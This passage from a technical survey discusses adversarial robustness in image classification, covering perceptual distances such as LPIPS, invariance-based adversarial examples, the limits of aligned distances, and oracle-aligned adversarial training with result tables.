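R-CLIP's better agreement with people on unaltered pictures also supports the reply, since a metric that had reverted to measuring pixel distance should have agreed with them less. Its robustness to L2 attacks is weaker support, because L2 and L∞ attacks overlap considerably. On a 224×224 image, an L∞ change of 4/255 can have an L2 size of about 6, twice the bound in the L2 test.

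E-LPIPS avoids most of the circularity because its robustness comes from random transformations, not from training on an Lp attack. But it still relies on hand-picked transformations, and warped images reversed 21% of its choices, which shows that shifts and flips don't cover every smooth distortion. Running StAdv and ReColorAdv directly against R-CLIP would show whether training against pixel changes works any better.

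## Limits that follow from any imperfect distance

Hardening a metric reduces its errors but does not eliminate them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that some of these errors cause failures whatever bound is chosen, and that building a distance without such errors would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their examples use Lp norms, but the argument applies to any distance, including LPIPS.

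### Two opposite failures

The argument relies on a *labeling oracle* O, which gives every image its true class or marks it as unrecognizable. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. Let f be a classifier that labels the image x correctly, and let x\* be an altered copy within the bound.

In a *sensitivity-based* adversarial example, the usual kind, the true class stays the same but the classifier's answer changes. The formal definition requires only that f(x\*) ≠ f(x), because it assumes that no change within the bound can alter the true class.

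In an *invariance-based* adversarial example, the class changes and the classifier's answer stays the same:

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x).$$

The altered image must still show a recognizable class. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already described two complementary failures, in which a classifier responds to changes that are irrelevant to the task or fails to respond to changes that matter.

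Adversarial training corrects only the sensitivity failure, and it teaches the invariance failure whenever the allowed set contains an image of another class.

### Three points on a line

Suppose images are points on a line, with the usual distance between them. The training image, at 0, shows a cat. The point at −3 shows the same cat slightly shifted, and the point at 2 shows a dog.

No bound includes the shifted cat at −3 and excludes the dog at 2. With a bound of 1, training covers neither image, so the classifier may get the shifted cat wrong. With a bound of 3, training covers both and teaches the classifier to call the dog a cat. A bound of 2.5 is worse because it includes the dog and leaves out the shifted cat. L2 distance has the same problem on CIFAR-10, where slightly rotated images are farther from their originals than some ruined images are.

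A different distance can resolve the conflict. If steps to the left of 0 count a third as much, the shifted cat is at distance 1 and the dog is still at 2, so a bound of 1.5 includes the cat and excludes the dog. PAT relies on LPIPS to make this kind of correction for real images.

### Why a perfect distance would solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class:

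$$O(x)=O(x_1)\neq O(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2).$$

They prove in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, by showing how to build each from the other.

Given an aligned distance, a classifier would need only one labeled image from each class. It could give a new image the label of the nearest stored image, because alignment guarantees that the stored image of the same class is nearer than the rest. On CIFAR-10, ten stored images would be enough to classify every recognizable picture of the ten classes without error.

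Given a perfect classifier f, let the distance between two images be 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

The lemma implies that searching for an aligned distance is a circular route to robustness, since anyone who had one could skip adversarial training and use the ten stored images. It doesn't show that either construction is impossible, or estimate the computation required.

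Near-perfect alignment would be almost as valuable. If a distance orders 99% of such triples correctly, each of the nine stored images from wrong classes has at most a 1% chance of being closer to the input than the one from the right class. The nearest-neighbor classifier is therefore right at least 91% of the time. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) studies practical classifiers that compare each image with stored prototypes. Versions based on Lp distances are not competitive on CIFAR-10, which is one reason the paper uses LPIPS.

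### Same class or same appearance

Lemma 4 rules out a perfect, easily computed substitute for human judgments of class, but a distance can still be better than L2. LPIPS can order more triples correctly than L2, and can leave a wider range of usable bounds on more images, even if it is not aligned.

Alignment is also a different requirement from matching human perception, and even the true perceptual distance d\* is misaligned. If someone repaints the head of a cat in a photograph as a dog's, the altered copy still looks more like the original than a photograph of another cat in another room does. An aligned distance must nevertheless put the photograph of the other cat closer to the original.

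The 0-or-1 distance in the proof is perfectly aligned but does not measure appearance, since all cat pictures are at distance 0 from one another. A bound of 0.5 under that distance would allow every image of the right class, including one with a conspicuous adversarial patch. That is essentially the unrestricted threat model, which PAT is not designed to cover.

PAT's own goal requires less. Let ε\*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image of another class. The bound ε should be large enough to include every invisible change to x and smaller than ε\*(x):

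$$\max_{\tilde x\ \text{looks like}\ x} d(x,\tilde x)\;\le\;\varepsilon\;<\;\varepsilon^*(x).$$

A misaligned distance can meet this condition, so Lemma 4 does not rule it out. Whether LPIPS meets the condition is an empirical question. Attacks can make LPIPS overestimate or underestimate differences, which suggests that it often fails the condition in the worst case.

Laidlaw and colleagues' human study does not estimate how many images within the bound have the wrong training label. Workers judged only whether two images looked different, not what the altered images showed, and a visible change may leave the class intact.

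### How often small changes alter the class

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance failures on MNIST. For each original image, their algorithm takes a digit from another class, rotates, shifts or resizes it to fit the original, and then moves the original toward it as far as the bound allows. They also altered 50 digits by hand. At an L∞ bound of 0.4, at least 70% of human judges agreed on a new label for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

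They then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at that bound. It kept the original label for 96% of the automatic images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The guarantee is valid, but it is based on matching the original label, even if people now see a different digit.

A bound of 0.4 is extreme, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn any digit into uniform gray. But the trade-off also appeared at L∞ bounds below 0.1, where the trained models were more vulnerable to these images than an undefended model. Adding rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but models trained at large bounds still did worse than the undefended one.

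Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) confirmed the trade-off in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. Ordinary adversarial training raised their MNIST network's accuracy on sensitivity-based examples from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered it on the handmade invariance-based ones from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0% and 71.0%, respectively.

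That compromise required ten people to label 500 altered digits, so it still needed an oracle, but for the training labels rather than the distance. When Rauter and colleagues retrained a standard network with the algorithm's own labels instead, its clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

For photographs, the best evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual L∞ bound of 8/255, then examined the 2,629 test images it got wrong. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions. By their criteria, the original class was no longer recognizable in 727 of them. In 39% of those, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the classifier.

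The count is rough because there were so few judges, all from the research team. But it shows class changes at less than a third of the L∞ bound that Sharif and colleagues had used, which weakens the argument that the problem is just oversized bounds. The classifier's robustness probably contributed to these changes. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on hardened networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. As classifiers improve, a growing share of successful attacks may change what people see.

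Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the benchmark, which raises their classifier's score to 79.49%. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) makes a similar correction mathematically, counting an attack only if it leaves the score that determines the true class unchanged.

Suppose the true class depends only on the first of two features, but a classifier computes 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, and an image scores 0.3. An unrestricted L2 attack can bring the score to zero with a change of 0.3, while an attack that leaves the first feature alone needs a change of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. At a bound of 0.4, the usual measure, which allows any change within the bound, counts a failure, but a stricter measure that allows changes only to the second feature does not. The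 stricter measure gives a lower limit on vulnerability, because it also excludes changes to the first feature that leave the true class the same. Computing it requires the true scoring rule, which nobody has for photographs.

### Networks that treat different images as equal

A distance built from a network inherits that network's blind spots. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) presents an algorithm for finding them. Given two unrelated photographs, it finds a near-copy of one that the network scores with the same confidence as the other. Confidence stays nearly constant along the straight line between the near-copy and the other photograph. These results are about a network's final output, however, whereas LPIPS compares its internal activations.

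Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people can recognize artificial images that produce nearly the same activations as natural ones at a chosen network layer. They made these images, called *model metamers*, by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels by gradient descent until the activations matched. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the originals. For all ten standard vision networks, metamers from the last layers were almost unrecognizable to people, although the networks still gave them the same labels as the originals.

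A distance that used only a late layer would rate two images as almost identical whenever their features at that layer nearly matched, even if the images looked different. Noise images that match a photograph's CLIP features are an example. LPIPS is better protected because it also compares early layers, which can differ even when a late layer matches. But early layers ignore very little, so they also register harmless changes. Choosing the layers therefore involves the same trade-off between sensitivity and invariance as choosing the bound.

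Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tried, but late-layer metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Other networks tended to misclassify a standard network's late-layer metamers, which suggests that many blind spots are specific to one network.

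Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found a related mismatch in robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time. The design guarantees an average of one half, because each answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers.

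The study's results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. Those classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The study did not test PAT, but it shows that resistance to small changes doesn't ensure human-like boundaries between classes.

### Training when the class may change

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, accept that the allowed set contains some images of the wrong class and adjust the training to account for them. They work mainly at an L∞ bound of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some attacked images look unchanged and others begin to resemble another class. Ordinary adversarial training gives 64.9% clean accuracy at this bound, compared with 81.1% at 8/255.

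Their *oracle-aligned adversarial training* (OA-AT) raises the bound gradually from 4/255 to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it trains the network to give similar predictions for the original and the attacked image. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of step:

- For changes that may alter the class, it runs a standard attack at a bound of at least 16/255 and shrinks the result to the current bound. The training target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the original and for the more heavily altered image. The original's weight falls from 1 to 0.8, so the network may partly change its answer.
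- For changes that should preserve the class, the attack maximizes cross-entropy minus λ times the LPIPS distance, with λ rising from 0 to 1. The target is the network's prediction for the original alone.

The mixed target uses the network as a rough substitute for the oracle. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by noting that large attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that look like the wrong class. LPIPS also has a smaller role here than in PAT. It guides the attack, but the L∞ bound still limits how much each pixel can change, so an error in LPIPS can't allow arbitrarily large changes.

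One paper computes LPIPS with a running average of the network being trained, because AlexNet distances failed to separate attacks that change an image's class from attacks that preserve it. This failure would be a serious weakness in AlexNet-bounded PAT, but the test was indirect. The paper treated attacks on an adversarially trained network as class-changing and attacks on a normal network as class-preserving, without asking people to label each image. It then measured the distances with an adversarially trained network, and attacks on such a network would naturally disturb its activations.

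The table compares OA-AT with AWP, a strong method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. The attacks in the last column use queries instead of gradients, and Addepalli and colleagues expect them to preserve each image's class.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Query attacks, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% |
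| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% |

OA-AT improves robustness at both bounds with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and takes about as long to train as AWP. Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is far higher than either method's AutoAttack score, but they used a larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic.

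The ablations on ResNet-18 show how much LPIPS contributes. The robustness figures here are for GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack.

| Version of OA-AT | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |
| Without LPIPS | 78.5% | 50.6% | 24.1% |
| Without LPIPS or mixed targets | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| The same, with the bound fixed at 16/255 | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |

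Gradually raising the bound recovers 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and LPIPS and the mixed targets together add another 3.1. Replacing LPIPS with a network trained to detect class-changing perturbations gives nearly the same results as the full method, so the benefit is not specific to LPIPS. The full method has the lowest accuracy under GAMA at 16/255, but this result is hard to interpret because some of those attacks may have changed the image's true class.

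Addepalli and colleagues also observed that low-contrast images change class at smaller bounds than high-contrast images. Because ε\*(x) varies, a single bound, such as PAT's, can be too large for some images and too small for others.
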